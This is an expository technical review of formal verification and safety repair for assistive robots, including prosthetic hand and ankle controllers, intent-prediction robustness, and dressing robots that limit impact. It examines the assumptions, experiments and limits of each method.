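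The model feeds the readings into a set of cosine functions with random frequencies and outputs a weighted sum of the results. Training adjusts only the weights. Roughly, each recording moves nearby predictions towards its own label, and its influence fades with distance. Predictions therefore rise smoothly from 0 at rest to 1 at the recorded fist, but they can fall again when the user's effort exceeds the recorded level. In one example, the predicted activation fell back to zero at about twice that level.

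People often squeeze harder to steady an object, so the hand would loosen its grip just as the user tried to tighten it. This is a form of wrongful withholding. Recording stronger squeezes would fill the gap in the data, but Guidotti and colleagues wanted to avoid that because it could strain and tire the user.

To state the requirement formally, they drew a straight line through the space of sensor readings:

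*x*(*t*) = *r* + *t*(*g* − *r*)

Here *r* is the average resting reading, *g* is the average reading during the fist, and *t* measures effort. At *t* = 0 the user is at rest, and at *t* = 1 they squeeze as hard as they did during calibration. If a sensor averages 10 at rest and 50 during the fist, it reads 70 at *t* = 1.5. With *f* as the predicted activation, the property is:

for every *t* ≥ 1, *f*(*x*(*t*)) ≥ 1

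The hand must therefore stay fully closed at any effort above the calibration level. The two wrist movements have their own line and property.

No model of this type could satisfy the property as literally stated, because a weighted sum of cosines averages zero over a long enough line and so must fall below 1 somewhere. The proof can therefore cover only a limited range of effort. *Repairing Learned Controllers with Convex Optimization*, a companion paper by the same group, sets the upper limit at the sensors' operating range, which is reasonable because stronger readings cannot occur.

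### Searching for a counterexample

To prove the property, Guidotti and colleagues used a satisfiability solver, a program that looks for values that satisfy a set of conditions at once. They had it search for a counterexample, an effort *t* of at least 1 with a predicted activation below 1. If the solver proves that no such *t* exists, the property holds.

The solver separates logic from arithmetic. Suppose the conditions are *x* ≥ *y*, *y* ≤ 0, and either *y* > 0 or *x* > 0. Since *y* ≤ 0 contradicts *y* > 0, *x* > 0 must hold. The solver then checks whether any numbers satisfy *x* ≥ *y*, *y* ≤ 0 and *x* > 0 together, and *x* = 1 and *y* = 0 do.

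No algorithm can exactly settle every question about arithmetic with cosines, so the solver uses a small numerical tolerance, δ. It reports either that no counterexample exists or that one exists once the conditions are loosened by δ. With a δ of 0.001, it might flag an effort at which the activation is 1.0005, although that value satisfies the property. Such a false alarm can lead to an unnecessary repair, but the solver will not miss a real counterexample.

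The repair is a loop:

1. The solver searches for a counterexample.
2. If it finds one, the software generates synthetic sensor readings scattered around that point.
3. The software labels them with an activation above 1 that grows with effort, continuing the straight rise from rest to fist.
4. It refits the model to the real and synthetic data together, and the solver searches again.

The loop ends when the solver proves that none of the three movements has a counterexample. It is not guaranteed to end, because refitting only pulls the predictions towards the synthetic labels and could create a new dip elsewhere. In the trial, the repair took 15 to 17 seconds on average. It happens once, after calibration, and does not slow the hand down in use.

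For comparison, the researchers built a second repair that replaced the solver with a grid search over efforts spaced 0.001 apart. The grid search alone proves nothing about the efforts in between, but the cosines are smooth, so any dip there would be small. For example, if the activation changed by at most 10 per unit of effort, it could fall at most 0.005 below the nearest tested value. If such a limit were known, the grid search would amount to a proof as long as every tested value exceeded 1 by that margin.

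### The trial with an on-screen hand

Eighteen able-bodied people took part in the trial, six in the first experiment and twelve in the second. They controlled a virtual hand on a screen and handled no real objects. In each task, participants had 15 seconds to match a target posture to within 15% and hold it for 1.5 seconds. Each person attempted 36 tasks, divided among the unrepaired controller and the two repaired ones.

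The first experiment tested ordinary use. Participants completed 79.17% of tasks with the solver-repaired controller, but success rates did not differ significantly between the three controllers. However, participants spent significantly more time at the required activation with either repaired controller.

The second experiment induced the fault by multiplying the predicted activation by 0.75. People who squeezed as hard as they had during calibration saw the virtual hand close only three-quarters of the way, so they squeezed harder.

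| Controller, second experiment | Tasks completed | Success rate | Time at required activation | Repair time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrepaired | 21 of 144 | 14.58% | 12.76% | none |
| Repaired with the solver | 67 of 144 | 46.53% | 46.79% | 16.7 s |
| Repaired with the grid search | 66 of 144 | 45.83% | 42.59% | 14.1 s |

The task counts assume 12 attempts per person with each controller, which reproduces the published percentages. Both repairs raised the success rate significantly, but the repair with a proof and the one without differed by only one successful task.

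The proved property could not have produced this improvement alone. If the 15% tolerance refers to full activation, the virtual hand had to reach 0.85, which requires an activation of 0.85 / 0.75, or about 1.13, before scaling, but the proof guarantees only 1. Both repairs used synthetic labels that slope upward, and that slope probably made the targets reachable.

Guidotti and colleagues still recommend the solver where its computing time is acceptable, because only it gives a guarantee. They expect that time to grow dramatically on harder problems, such as controllers with more movements, while the grid search should stay practical.

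*Repairing Learned Controllers with Convex Optimization* (Guidotti, Leofante and colleagues, 2019), from the same group, describes a way to repair the model without synthetic data. The model's output is a weighted sum, so any requirement on the output at a known point is a linear condition on the weights, which standard optimisation software can handle. The software searches for a small change in the weights that keeps the output at 0 for rest and close to 1 for the recorded movement, and raises it to at least 1 at every counterexample. The search also aims to preserve accuracy on a subset of the training recordings.

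The size of that subset affected the repair in tests on 18 datasets of 320 recordings each. With every tenth recording and 300 cosine functions, the repair took about three minutes and raised the mean squared error on the training data from 0.0005 to 0.0012. With every hundredth recording, the repair had only three recordings to preserve. It then took 36 seconds with 150 cosine functions, but raised the error from 0.0009 to 0.0349. With 200 or more functions, the repair failed on all 18 datasets. This method looks for counterexamples only at evenly spaced points, so the paper's claim that the repaired controllers are "mathematically guaranteed to be safe" is too strong.

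### What the straight line leaves out

Both repairs of the hand controller concern one line per movement in the eight-dimensional space of sensor readings. A real squeeze stays on its line only if all eight readings change in proportion. Guidotti and colleagues cite physiological evidence that this is roughly true, but warn that extreme wrist flexion or muscle fatigue would seriously invalidate the assumption. They expect the smoothness of the cosines to give some protection close to the line, although the proof does not cover readings there.

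A shifted bracelet also breaks the assumption. Its eight sensors sit 45 degrees apart, so if the bracelet turns by that much, each sensor reads the muscle its neighbour used to read. The signals for a fist then form a different line, which the solver's proof does not cover.

The property also assumes that a strong signal along the line always means the user wants to grip. Someone who tenses their forearm while pushing themselves up from a chair might produce a similar signal, and the repaired hand would close fully. The solver cannot check this assumption because no sensor measures intent. The repair may therefore reduce wrongful withholding but increase wrongful assistance, which the trial did not measure.

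A hand that never opened would also satisfy the property. The resting recordings in the training data make this unlikely, but the proof does not rule it out. Guidotti and colleagues suggest further properties for the solver to check, for instance that activation rises steadily between rest and fist, or that the wrist does not turn when the user only wants to grip. Even with more properties, detecting a shifted bracelet or a tired muscle would require a separate check on the incoming signals, such as a conformal gate.

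### An ankle prosthesis repaired at 150 points

The hand's property concerns only effort, but a walking controller has many inputs that change together, so a line cannot describe them. In *Safe Robot Learning in Assistive Devices through Neural Network Repair*, Majd, Clark and colleagues (2023) therefore repaired an ankle controller at individual sample points. The controller is a neural network with three hidden layers of 32 units that reads the angle and angular velocity of the thigh and shin over ten time steps and outputs a target ankle angle for the motor. It learned from recordings of an able-bodied person walking without a prosthesis.

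This controller has no gate that can refuse to act, so the safety limits apply directly to its commands. Majd and colleagues imposed three:

- **Range:** the commanded ankle angle stays between −14 and 24 degrees, which protects the user's balance and keeps the device away from its mechanical stops. A stricter upper limit of 10 degrees applied in simulation.
- **Rate:** consecutive commands differ by at most 2 degrees, which prevents abrupt movements. The paper gives this limit in degrees per second, but at that speed the ankle would take 19 seconds to cross its range, so the limit must be per time step.
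- **Forbidden postures:** when the thigh is between −2 and −0.5 degrees, the ankle may not be between 1 and 3 degrees. The numbers are only an example of a posture that a clinician might want a patient to avoid, perhaps because it increases the risk of osteoarthritis.

The repair changes the weights of one layer. Optimisation software finds new weights that minimise the squared error between the network's outputs and the recorded ankle angles, plus a penalty for the largest change to any weight. The outputs must satisfy the safety limit at every sample in the repair set.

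The difficulty is that each hidden unit outputs its input *z* if *z* is positive and 0 otherwise. The software represents this choice with a switch φ that can only be 0 or 1. If *z* always lies between a negative lower bound *l* and a positive upper bound *u*, the unit's output *h* has to satisfy four conditions:

*h* ≥ 0, *h* ≥ *z*, *h* ≤ *u*φ, and *h* ≤ *z* − *l*(1 − φ)

When φ is 1, these conditions force *h* to equal *z*, and when φ is 0, they force *h* to be 0. Because the switches are whole numbers and the error is squared, the problem is a mixed-integer quadratic programme. Repairing the last hidden layer at 150 samples takes 150 × 32 = 4,800 switches. The method changes only one layer at a time because changing two would multiply unknown weights by each other, which the programme cannot represent. The choice of layer matters because no change to the output layer alone could satisfy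 the rate limit or avoid the forbidden postures.

Any solution satisfies the limit at all 150 samples, because the software treats the limit as a strict condition. Ordinary training does not guarantee this, since it only reduces the average error. The evidence for other inputs comes from 2,000 test samples. The table gives the percentage of violations that each method removed and, after the slash, the percentage of previously safe samples that it made unsafe.

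| Method | Range | Rate | Forbidden postures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed-integer repair | 99% / 0.09% | 98% / 0.19% | 93% / 0.11% |
| Retraining from scratch | 98% / 0.65% | 98% / 0.28% | 76% / 0.12% |
| Fine-tuning | 97% / 0.95% | 88% / 2.47% | 72% / 0.27% |
| REASSURE, which adds local patches | 97% / 0% | 19% / 85% | no solution |

Retraining did almost as well on the range and rate limits, although the researchers first had to write safe target outputs by hand. The mixed-integer repair had a clear advantage only on the forbidden postures, and even there it left 7% of the violations.

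A line of code can enforce the range limit more simply than repair, and for every input, by replacing any command above 24 degrees with 24 and any below −14 with −14. A similar limiter can restrict the change between commands. Repair may still produce smoother motion, because the network can adjust before it reaches a limit. Repair is also more useful for the forbidden postures, where a simple limiter would have to set either 1 or 3 degrees and could jump between them.

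In the walking test, the person who had supplied the training data wore a carbon-fibre brace that attaches a prosthetic ankle to an intact leg. The brace's extra weight and off-centre position encourage slower, more asymmetrical strides than those in the training data. The commands stayed within the range and rate limits during ten minutes of walking. This is encouraging evidence for inputs beyond the 150 samples, but it comes from one able-bodied person. It also covers only the commands, not the ankle's actual angle, which depends on the user's weight and on how closely the motor follows the command.

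### From samples to neighbourhoods

A verifier can extend the guarantee from single samples to the regions around them. *Certifiably-correct Control Policies for Safe Learning and Adaptation in Assistive Robotics* (Majd, Clark and colleagues, 2023) alternates the repair with a verifier that never passes a network containing a violation. The verifier searches for unsafe inputs near the samples, and the next repair includes any it finds. If the loop ends, the limit holds throughout the region searched.

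The test used the range limit, which held around every sample after one round when each input could change by up to 0.5. When the allowed change was up to 1, the limit held around 88% of samples after two rounds and all of them after three. It is still unproved for inputs outside these neighbourhoods. The neighbourhoods may also contain inputs that a real leg could not produce, because the verifier can alter each of the 40 readings separately, while a real leg moves continuously from one time step to the next.

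Computing time limits both versions. The mixed-integer repair took an average of two to eight minutes on the small network. On a network with 256 units per layer, Majd and colleagues stopped the software after ten hours and kept the best solution it had found. On a network with 64 units per layer, changing only ten units gave nearly the same result in 30 minutes instead of six hours, but some choices of ten units had no solution. The hand controller's 17-second repair fits into a calibration session, but a ten-hour repair would be hard to repeat each time a clinician adjusted the device.

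A later method drops the proof to control quantities that the network does not output. In *Repairing Neural Networks for Safety in Robotic Systems using Predictive Models*, Majd, Clark and colleagues (2024) tried to keep heel pressure below 50 newtons per square centimetre. A second network predicts the pressure over the next 30 time steps, and gradient-based training adjusts the controller until the predicted pressure is acceptable on every training sample. In a walking test with one person, the pressure stayed below the limit, even when the controller received no pressure readings.

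The result depends on the second network, which learned from someone walking on their own foot rather than on the prosthesis. In a simulation in the same paper, a mobile robot in a virtual hospital used a learned model to predict collisions, and a less accurate predictor mainly made the robot fail at its task. More than 94% of samples were safe at every level of predictor accuracy tested, but the robot reached its goal on fewer than 90% of trips when the predictor was less than 96% accurate.

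### Should an intent model ignore small changes?

Verifiers for neural networks often check robustness, meaning that the output stays the same for every input within a small distance of a given sample. This makes sense for photographs, because changing a few pixels does not turn a panda into another animal, but it less clearly makes sense for human movement. In *Verification of Deep Neural Networks in Control Systems*, Liu (2023) asks whether an intent model should be robust around every human trajectory, and gives an example in which slightly altering an arm movement changes it from reaching to assembling.

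Liu and Liu (2021) tested this earlier, in *Data Efficient Human Intention Prediction*, on recordings of upper-body movements in factory work. They used a verifier to find the smallest change to a movement that altered the predicted intention, and a human expert then labelled the altered movement. If the expert kept the original label, the network had made an error, whereas a new label meant the change in prediction was justified. They added both kinds of example to the training data with the expert's label. To save effort, the system consulted the expert only about larger changes and otherwise kept the original label.

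The comparison method gave every altered movement its original label to make the network robust everywhere. This trained the network to ignore differences that mattered for the label, and its accuracy fell from 82.53% after 500 passes through the training data to 58.52% after 5,000. Ordinary training ended at 81.55%, and training with the expert's labels reached 92.03%.

If sensor noise changes a reading, the decision should stay the same, but if the person moved differently, the decision may need to change. These cases can't be distinguished from the altered numbers alone, which are all a verifier has. Engineers could measure how much the readings vary when someone repeats the same movement with the same intention, and require robustness only within that distance. This would fail if two intentions produced movements closer together than the noise. The property for the prosthetic hand avoids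 the problem by specifying which way the output may go when effort increases, rather than requiring it to stay the same.

The same choice arises in recent work on predicting pedestrians' paths. *Certified Human Trajectory Prediction* (2024) uses randomised smoothing, which adds random noise to the input many times and takes the mean or median of the resulting predictions. This gives guaranteed bounds on how far the prediction can move when the input changes slightly. *TrajRS* (2026) uses a more useful criterion, requiring the prediction to stay within a set distance of the path the person actually took. However, it keeps that path fixed while altering the input, so it treats every alteration as a measurement error. *Evaluating randomized smoothing as a defense against adversarial attacks in trajectory prediction* (2026) found that smoothing reduced errors on deliberately corrupted inputs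 with little or no loss of accuracy on clean ones, but it leaves certified guarantees to future work.

A bound on changes in the output may also be too loose to protect a decision. Bindra (2026), in *When Certificates Fail*, tested networks that use brain signals to identify which movement a person is imagining. The certificate limits the change in output to at most *L*ε when the input changes by ε, where *L* is a calculated limit on the network's sensitivity. It held for all nine people tested at ε = 0.25, yet deliberately chosen changes of that size reduced one network's accuracy by 25.7%.

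These results are compatible because the certificate limits how far each score can move but does not guarantee a correct decision. Suppose the network scores "left hand" 3 and "right hand" 2, and the certificate allows each score to move by up to 5. The scores can swap places without violating the bound. To protect the decision, the gap between the scores has to be larger than the combined movement the certificate allows, which is 10 here. Bindra used an algorithm to find the most damaging changes, so the loss of accuracy cannot be used to predict the effect of ordinary sensor noise.

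## A dressing robot with a safety proof based on a learned model of the arm

A dressing robot needs to predict what the person will do next because it works within centimetres of an arm that can move at any time. The repairs to the prosthetic hand and ankle limit what a controller outputs for given sensor readings, but they do not make such predictions. *Provably Safe and Efficient Motion Planning with Uncertain Human Dynamics* (2021) presents a planner that learns how a person's hand responds to the robot. Li, Figueroa and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, the planner keeps the person safe with high probability for as long as it runs. They intend it for home robots that start with only a general model of their user and have to learn the rest without hurting anyone.

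### Why avoiding all contact fails

Many motion planners treat safety as collision avoidance. They predict the region the person could occupy and plan a path outside it. In the test by Li and colleagues, a robot arm pulled a sleeveless jacket up a person's arm, and the width of the armhole limited how far the gripper could be from the arm. In the strictest version, the limit was 8 centimetres from the arm's centre line. If a planner can predict the arm's position only to within 10 centimetres, every position outside the predicted region is too far away for the jacket to fit. The robot then doesn't move, which roboticists call the freezing robot problem. This is a form of wrongful withholding, caused here by the safety rule itself.

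Li and colleagues therefore count the person as safe if the robot either does not touch them or touches them gently enough. The gripper may enter the region where the arm could be, provided that a collision there would be harmless. To judge this, the planner calculates the push that a collision would deliver:

Ω = (*e* + 1) · |*v*ᵣ − *v*ₕ| / (1/*m*ᵣ + 1/*m*ₕ)

Here *v*ᵣ and *v*ₕ are the velocities of the robot and the hand just before contact, and *m*ᵣ and *m*ₕ are their masses. The number *e* measures how much they bounce, from 0 if they stay together after the collision to 1 if they separate as fast as they met. The formula follows from Newton's laws. A push of size Ω changes the robot's velocity by Ω/*m*ᵣ and the hand's by Ω/*m*ₕ in the opposite direction, and the sizes of these changes must add up to the speed at which the two met plus the speed at which they separate.

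Suppose a 4-kilogram robot hits a 2-kilogram hand at a relative speed of 0.25 metres per second, with no bounce. Then Ω = 0.25 / (1/4 + 1/2), or about 0.33 kg·m/s. If the robot and the hand move at the same velocity, Ω is zero however fast they travel. The dressing trial used a limit of 1 kg·m/s, which for these masses would allow a relative speed of up to 0.75 metres per second.

If the person braces their arm against a chair, the hand can hardly move and behaves like a much larger mass. As *m*ₕ grows, the example's result rises from 0.33 towards 1 kg·m/s at the same speed.

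Li and colleagues describe Ω as an impact force, but it has the units of impulse, which is force multiplied by time. An impulse of 0.33 kg·m/s corresponds to an average force of 3.3 newtons if the contact lasts a tenth of a second and 33 newtons if it lasts a hundredth. A limit on Ω therefore does not limit the peak force unless engineers also know how soft the contact is. The formula also ignores slow pressure, so a gripper that gradually squeezes an arm against an armrest, or a sleeve that catches and pulls, could pass the test.

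### From recorded movements to a safe plan

The planner represents the hand as a point that moves in time steps:

next hand position = current hand position + *g*(hand position, robot position)

The function *g* describes how the hand moves for each combination of the two positions. It is unknown, so the robot estimates it with a Gaussian process, a model that fits smooth functions to data and gives a standard deviation σ with each prediction. The standard deviation is small near recorded positions and grows with distance from them. Dividing the predicted movement by the length of a time step gives the hand's velocity.

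The proof turns each standard deviation into an error limit. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true movement in each direction differs from the prediction by at most βσ, where

β = *B* + 4λ√(γ + 1 + ln(1/δ))

*B* is an assumed limit on how irregular *g* can be, λ is the size of the measurement noise, and γ is the most information that the given number of measurements could provide about *g*. With illustrative values of *B* = 2, λ = 0.5 and γ = 5, β is 8.0 for a δ of 0.05 and 8.5 for a δ of 0.01. Requiring more certainty widens the limits only slightly, whereas any increase in *B* raises β by the same amount.

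The software then encloses all the hand positions within these limits in an ellipsoid, a three-dimensional oval. It predicts the next step from every position in that ellipsoid, encloses the results in another ellipsoid, and repeats this for a few steps. The ellipsoids tend to grow because uncertainty about one step carries over into the next. A second series of ellipsoids encloses the possible velocities.

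The assistance gate is the set of conditions a plan has to meet before the robot may follow it:

1. Every position ellipsoid lies inside the workspace, a box around the person in which the model applies.
2. At each step, the gripper is outside the position ellipsoid, or the impact would be below the limit for every velocity in the velocity ellipsoid.
3. The robot is stationary at the end of the plan.
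4. The plan respects the robot's own limits on position, speed and control.

The planner replaces the either-or condition with a single inequality:

*S* ≤ max(0.01*C*, 1000*C*)

*C* is positive when the gripper is outside the position ellipsoid and negative when it is inside. *S* is at most zero when the impact is certain to stay below the limit. If the gripper is inside the ellipsoid with *C* = −0.5, *S* must be at most −0.005, slightly stricter than necessary. If it is outside with *C* = 0.5, *S* can be as high as 500, so the impact limit hardly matters. This version rejects some safe plans but never accepts an unsafe one.

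The robot carries out only the first step of an accepted plan. It then measures the hand's position, updates the model and plans again. Every accepted plan ends with the robot at rest, so if the robot cannot find a new plan that meets the conditions, it safely finishes the previous one and then holds still.

### What the proof guarantees

The guarantee applies if the robot starts at rest, the person is safe, and their hand is inside the workspace. Then, with a probability of at least 1 − δ, at every later time step the hand is in the workspace and the robot either avoids a collision or keeps its impact below the limit. If δ is 0.05, the whole session is safe with a probability of at least 95%, however long it lasts.

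This risk does not build up over a session, unlike the cup gate's risk of error, which applies to each decision. Because *g* never changes, the only chance event is whether measurement noise makes the model's error limits exclude it. The proof shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the limits contain *g* at every position and after every update, which protects the person at every step. The proof assumes that people always follow *g*, so δ does not measure how often they behave unexpectedly.

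The guarantee is therefore model-relative. It also covers only wrongful assistance, so it does not ensure that the person ever gets the jacket on.

### Four assumptions about a person's arm

The proof first assumes that behaviour in the workspace is deterministic, so the same positions of hand and robot always lead to the same next movement. Li and colleagues defend this assumption for simple movements such as reaching for a goal. However, the model has no memory, even of the direction the hand was moving. If someone raises a hand to scratch their head and lowers it along the same path while the robot is still, the hand passes through each point in two directions, and no single function *g* can describe both.

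A change of mind breaks the assumption in the same way, because different movements now follow from the same positions. In a Gaussian process with fixed settings, the predicted uncertainty σ depends on where the measurements were taken and not on whether they matched the predictions, so a surprising movement does not widen the ellipsoids. A spasm is worse because it can happen at any position. If each step carried an independent 0.1% chance of a spasm, the chance of at least one would be about 1% over 11 steps and 5% over 49, so the risk would build up over the session after all. A planner could prepare for every movement the person is physically able to make, but such worst-case prediction can bring back the freezing problem.

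The second assumption is that *g* is smooth, with its irregularity limited by *B*, even during collisions. Li and colleagues consider this strong but reasonable for a slow robot with compliant control, which makes the robot yield to contact like a spring. A person who changes their mind may still move smoothly, but a spasm can move the hand much further in one step than *B* allows. The right size of *B* for someone who occasionally has spasms can't be determined from their calm movement alone.

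A tremor is harder to classify. If the model treats the shaking as measurement noise, it averages the shaking out, and the ellipsoids enclose the average path while the real hand shakes around it. A hand that moves 1 centimetre to either side five times a second reaches a top speed of about 0.31 metres per second, more than the speed difference in the collision example. If a time step spans several shakes, the calculated velocity could still be close to zero because the hand ends the step near where it began.

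The third assumption is that the hand and robot are point masses. In the proof, they collide only if the two points coincide, so a gripper 2 centimetres from the centre of a hand would count as not touching it, although a real hand is wider than that. The uncertainty in the ellipsoids provides some clearance at first, but this clearance shrinks as the model becomes more certain, so engineers would have to add the width of the hand and gripper separately.

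For dressing, the software also treats the arm as a straight line from the hand to a fixed shoulder and places copies of the hand's ellipsoid along it. This model fails when the elbow bends. If the forearm and upper arm are each 28 centimetres long, moving the hand 6 centimetres closer to the shoulder pushes the elbow almost 13 centimetres off the line. A spasm could cause this suddenly, and so would a deliberate movement such as reaching to scratch one's nose. A small tremor might hardly move the elbow, but the proof covers only a straight arm.

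Finally, the proof assumes that stopping is always safe. It assumes that once the robot is at rest and the person is safe in the workspace, the person will stay there and never injure themselves against the robot. But if a 2-kilogram hand swings into the stationary 4-kilogram robot at 1 metre per second, the formula gives 1.33 kg·m/s without any bounce, which is above the limit used for dressing. A spasm could cause such a blow, while a tremor might cause repeated light knocks. Someone who changes their mind and pulls their arm back has to pull against a jacket that the robot is still holding. Li and colleagues note that the robot could instead switch to gravity compensation, in which its motors support only its own weight. This would make the robot easier to push away, but engineers would still have to show that the fallback is safe.

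### What the experiments tested

In their experiments, Li and colleagues replaced the proof's error limits with ones based on a fixed β of 2, because the theoretical value was too conservative for the robot to complete its tasks. This compromise is common in research of this kind, but it means the guarantee of 1 − δ did not apply to the robot they tested. They aimed to measure efficiency, and they refer readers to earlier research for tests of the safety guarantee.

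The first experiment was a two-dimensional simulation in which a robot and a person each moved towards a goal. The person ignored, approached or avoided the robot in each of five environments, which made 15 combinations. The model started with 45 measurements of the person moving while the robot stood still. The researchers compared the new planner, at impact limits of 0.6 and 0.3, with a version that had to avoid every collision. They ran 30 trials in each condition.

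No unsafe collisions occurred. The new planner needed significantly fewer steps than the version that avoided all contact, and it needed fewer with the looser impact limit than with the stricter one, but each step took longer to plan. The paper presents the absence of unsafe collisions as verifying the guarantee, but with β fixed at 2 it is only experimental evidence. After thirty trials without a failure, the true failure rate in that condition could still be as high as 9.5%, at 95% confidence. The simulated people also had no tremors or spasms.

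The dressing trial had one participant, whose fist was already in the armhole at the start. The model began with 16 measurements from two runs in which she pulled the jacket on with her other hand while the robot kept still. The robot then dressed her using each planner with three different limits on the distance between gripper and arm.

| Greatest distance from arm | Contact allowed: steps | Contact allowed: time | No contact allowed: steps | No contact allowed: time |
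|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 cm | 11 | 29.30 s | 49 | 223.52 s |
| 8.5 cm | 13 | 23.22 s | 40 | 87.02 s |
| 9 cm | 12 | 22.57 s | 32 | 25.78 s |

With a permitted distance of 8 centimetres, allowing gentle contact made dressing more than seven times faster. The planner that did not allow contact had to collect many more measurements before its ellipsoids were small enough to leave a path between them and the edge of the permitted distance. At 9 centimetres, the two planners took almost the same time. The advantage therefore depends on how tightly the garment fits, but with only one participant, the test could not measure how it would vary between people.

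The trial measured only steps and time, so it doesn't show how hard the gripper touched her. The robot was in the same place in all the initial recordings, so they could not show how her movement would change once the robot moved, which the model has to predict. The ellipsoids widen as the robot moves away from that place, but at first the settings of the Gaussian process determine how fast they widen, not anything she did.

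### Learned policies for moving arms

More recent dressing robots handle moving arms without a safety proof, using a learned policy, a neural network that turns sensor readings directly into gripper movements. In *Force-Modulated Visual Policy for Robot-Assisted Dressing with Arm Motions*, Hao, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained one first in simulation, where the arms stayed still because the simulator could not reliably model cloth on a moving arm. They then trained it on recordings of 192 trials with eight people who moved their arms while the robot dressed them. The network combines a three-dimensional camera image with the force at the gripper, which gives information about the part of the arm hidden by the sleeve.

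Training rewarded the network for progress up the arm and penalised it for force. With *f* as the force in newtons, the force term was

−min(1, *f*/8)²

with a weight of 0.1. At 4 newtons it is −0.25, and at 8 newtons it reaches −1. It stays there for any stronger force, so the penalty discourages ordinary pressure but treats 17 newtons no differently from 8. Protection against stronger forces came from outside the network. The robot used impedance control, a form of compliant control, and a trial ended if the measured force exceeded 18 newtons or the participant asked to stop.

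Twelve people aged 21 to 39 took part in 264 trials, of which 168 tested the new policy and 96 tested two older ones. Participants wore two garments with long, narrow sleeves and performed seven movements, such as waving, using a phone and lowering the arm. The sleeve covered an average of 85% of the whole arm and 74% of the upper arm. When participants lowered the arm, it covered only 40% of the upper arm.

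That failure is relevant to the assumption that stopping is safe. Hao and colleagues suggest that the sleeve hid most of the lowered arm from the camera. They also report that participants often pulled the garment and gripper down with considerable force because they found it hard to lower their arm. A robot that stopped rigidly at that moment would have resisted the person's attempt to lower their arm.

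One of the older policies had a gate that discarded a proposed movement if a learned model predicted too much total force over the next five steps. If every proposal was too forceful, the robot chose the one with the lowest predicted force instead of stopping. In a simulation with moving arms, this policy covered 37% of the upper arm, compared with 36% without the gate and 64% for the new policy. Hao and colleagues attribute the poor result to uncertainty about where the arm would go next. The same uncertainty would enlarge the ellipsoids in the planner by Li and colleagues, or make them wrong if the model did not capture it.

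In *Dressing in Motion*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a policy on 210 human-guided demonstrations with people who kept their arms still. To handle movement, separate software compares successive camera images of the uncovered part of the arm, estimates how far the arm has moved and shifts the gripper's target to match. A limit on each correction prevents sudden jumps but also stops the robot from following very fast movements closely. The software reacts to movement that has already happened, so it does not need a model of the person's intentions.

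Nine people took part in 252 trials of several methods, with 36 trials for each method. With the new policy, the garment covered 88% of the arm on average. The paper gives this as the average "over all 252 trials", but it must refer to the 36 trials with the new policy, because the separate results for the three garments also average 88%. In another 150 trials, people swung their arms by 20 to 100 centimetres at up to one swing a second. Performance declined only when the swings were both large (80 centimetres or more) and fast (at least 0.8 a second).

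That range includes movements far outside what the proof by Li and colleagues can support. If an 80-centimetre swing is measured from end to end, the hand reaches about 2 metres per second at 0.8 swings a second. With the masses used earlier, hitting a stationary gripper at that speed would give an Ω of 2.7 kg·m/s. Sun and colleagues tested whether the robot kept dressing during such movements, which is useful evidence against wrongful withholding. They did not test how hard the robot would hit someone if it failed to follow the arm.

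The evidence of safety in these studies consists mainly of limits on the robot and the experience of participants.

| | Li and colleagues | Hao and colleagues | Sun and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| People dressed | 1 | 12 | 9 |
| Limit on contact | Predicted impact of 1 kg·m/s | Measured force of 18 N | Tool force of 120 N; joint momentum of 20 kg·m/s |
| Force readings guide the movement | No | Yes | No |
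| Arm movement tested | Straight arm during dressing | Six copied movements and one improvised | Six set patterns and wide swings |
| Basis for the safety claim | Proof, under four assumptions | Force stop, yielding control and user ratings | Force and momentum limits and user ratings |

A force stop responds the same way whether the arm moved because of a spasm or a change of mind. However, it acts only after the force has built up, and it depends on an accurate force reading. Hao and colleagues estimated force from the torques in the robot's joints and warn that the estimates may be noisy. The force limit also needs a medical justification. Sun and colleagues used a limit almost seven times as high as Hao and colleagues did for the same task.

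In the study by Hao and colleagues, participants generally agreed that the force was appropriate and the process comfortable. Such ratings can reveal discomfort that a force sensor might miss, but they cannot show how often rare injuries occur. The published results omit peak forces and the number of trials that ended at the 18-newton limit. Even if none of the 12 participants experienced a dangerous force, up to 22% of similar people might, at 95% confidence. The 168 trials do not lower this figure much if the danger depends on the person.

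The intended users may also move differently. Hao and colleagues chose seven large movements to represent tremors, muscle stiffness and shifts in posture, but the participants copied six of them from videos. Recordings of people who have tremors or spasms would help both approaches. Engineers could measure the forces these movements produce against a yielding robot and count how often the hand leaves the ellipsoids a planner predicted for it.

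## Robots that become more cautious when a person defies prediction

The dressing planner by Li and colleagues does not become less certain when a person moves unexpectedly. Engineers have tried other ways of dealing with surprises: planning for every possible movement, having the robot continually check how well its predictions fit, or relying on the person to avoid harm.

### Planning for every possible movement

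The most cautious assumption is that a person could move in any direction at up to a maximum speed *v*, which requires no learned predictor. After *t* seconds, the person must be within a distance *vt* of where they started, a region roboticists call the reachable set. If a hand can move at up to 2 metres per second, its reachable set after 0.3 seconds is a sphere with a radius of 2 × 0.3 = 0.6 metres. A robot that takes 0.3 seconds to detect the hand and stop must therefore keep at least 0.6 metres away while moving, plus an allowance for sensor error and the distance it covers while stopping.

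Avoiding a person's entire reachable set protects bystanders whatever they intend, including someone who trips or changes their mind, but it rules out help that requires touch. A hand moving at 2 metres per second covers 8 centimetres, the strictest distance limit in the dressing trial, in 0.04 seconds. Even a robot that could stop instantly would fail the test, because the sleeve has to go over an arm that is inside the reachable set from the start. The rule can also stop a robot that doesn't need to touch anyone. Bajcsy (2022), in *Bridging Safety and Learning in Human-Robot Interaction*, points out that the reachable set often fills so much of the workspace that no guaranteed safe path to the goal exists.

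Zeestraten, Pereira and colleagues (2016) reduced this drawback in *Online Motion Synthesis with Minimal Intervention Control and Formal Safety Guarantees* by using two estimates of where a person's arm will go. A long-term plan avoids the arm's expected movement, and a short-term check covers every movement the arm could make. Both estimates are based on a maximum arm acceleration *a* instead of a maximum speed. Apart from measurement error, after time *t* the hand must be within ½*at*² of the point it would have reached at its current velocity.

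For the worst case, the researchers set the acceleration limit *a* at 189 metres per second squared, based on 38 people aged 18 to 49 who punched and swung their arms as fast as they could. For expected movement, they chose 10. After a tenth of a second, the two limits give radii of about 95 and 5 centimetres. The robot learns about its own task, not the person. It learns a range of acceptable paths from demonstrations, so the planner can find a detour that still completes the task.

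Every 16.7 milliseconds, the software checks the next piece of the plan together with a complete stop after it. If the robot would stay outside the worst-case region throughout, it carries out that piece. Otherwise it performs the stop that the software verified one step earlier. A poor prediction of the arm's movement can therefore cause needless stops, but it cannot make the moving robot hit an arm that stays within the acceleration limit.

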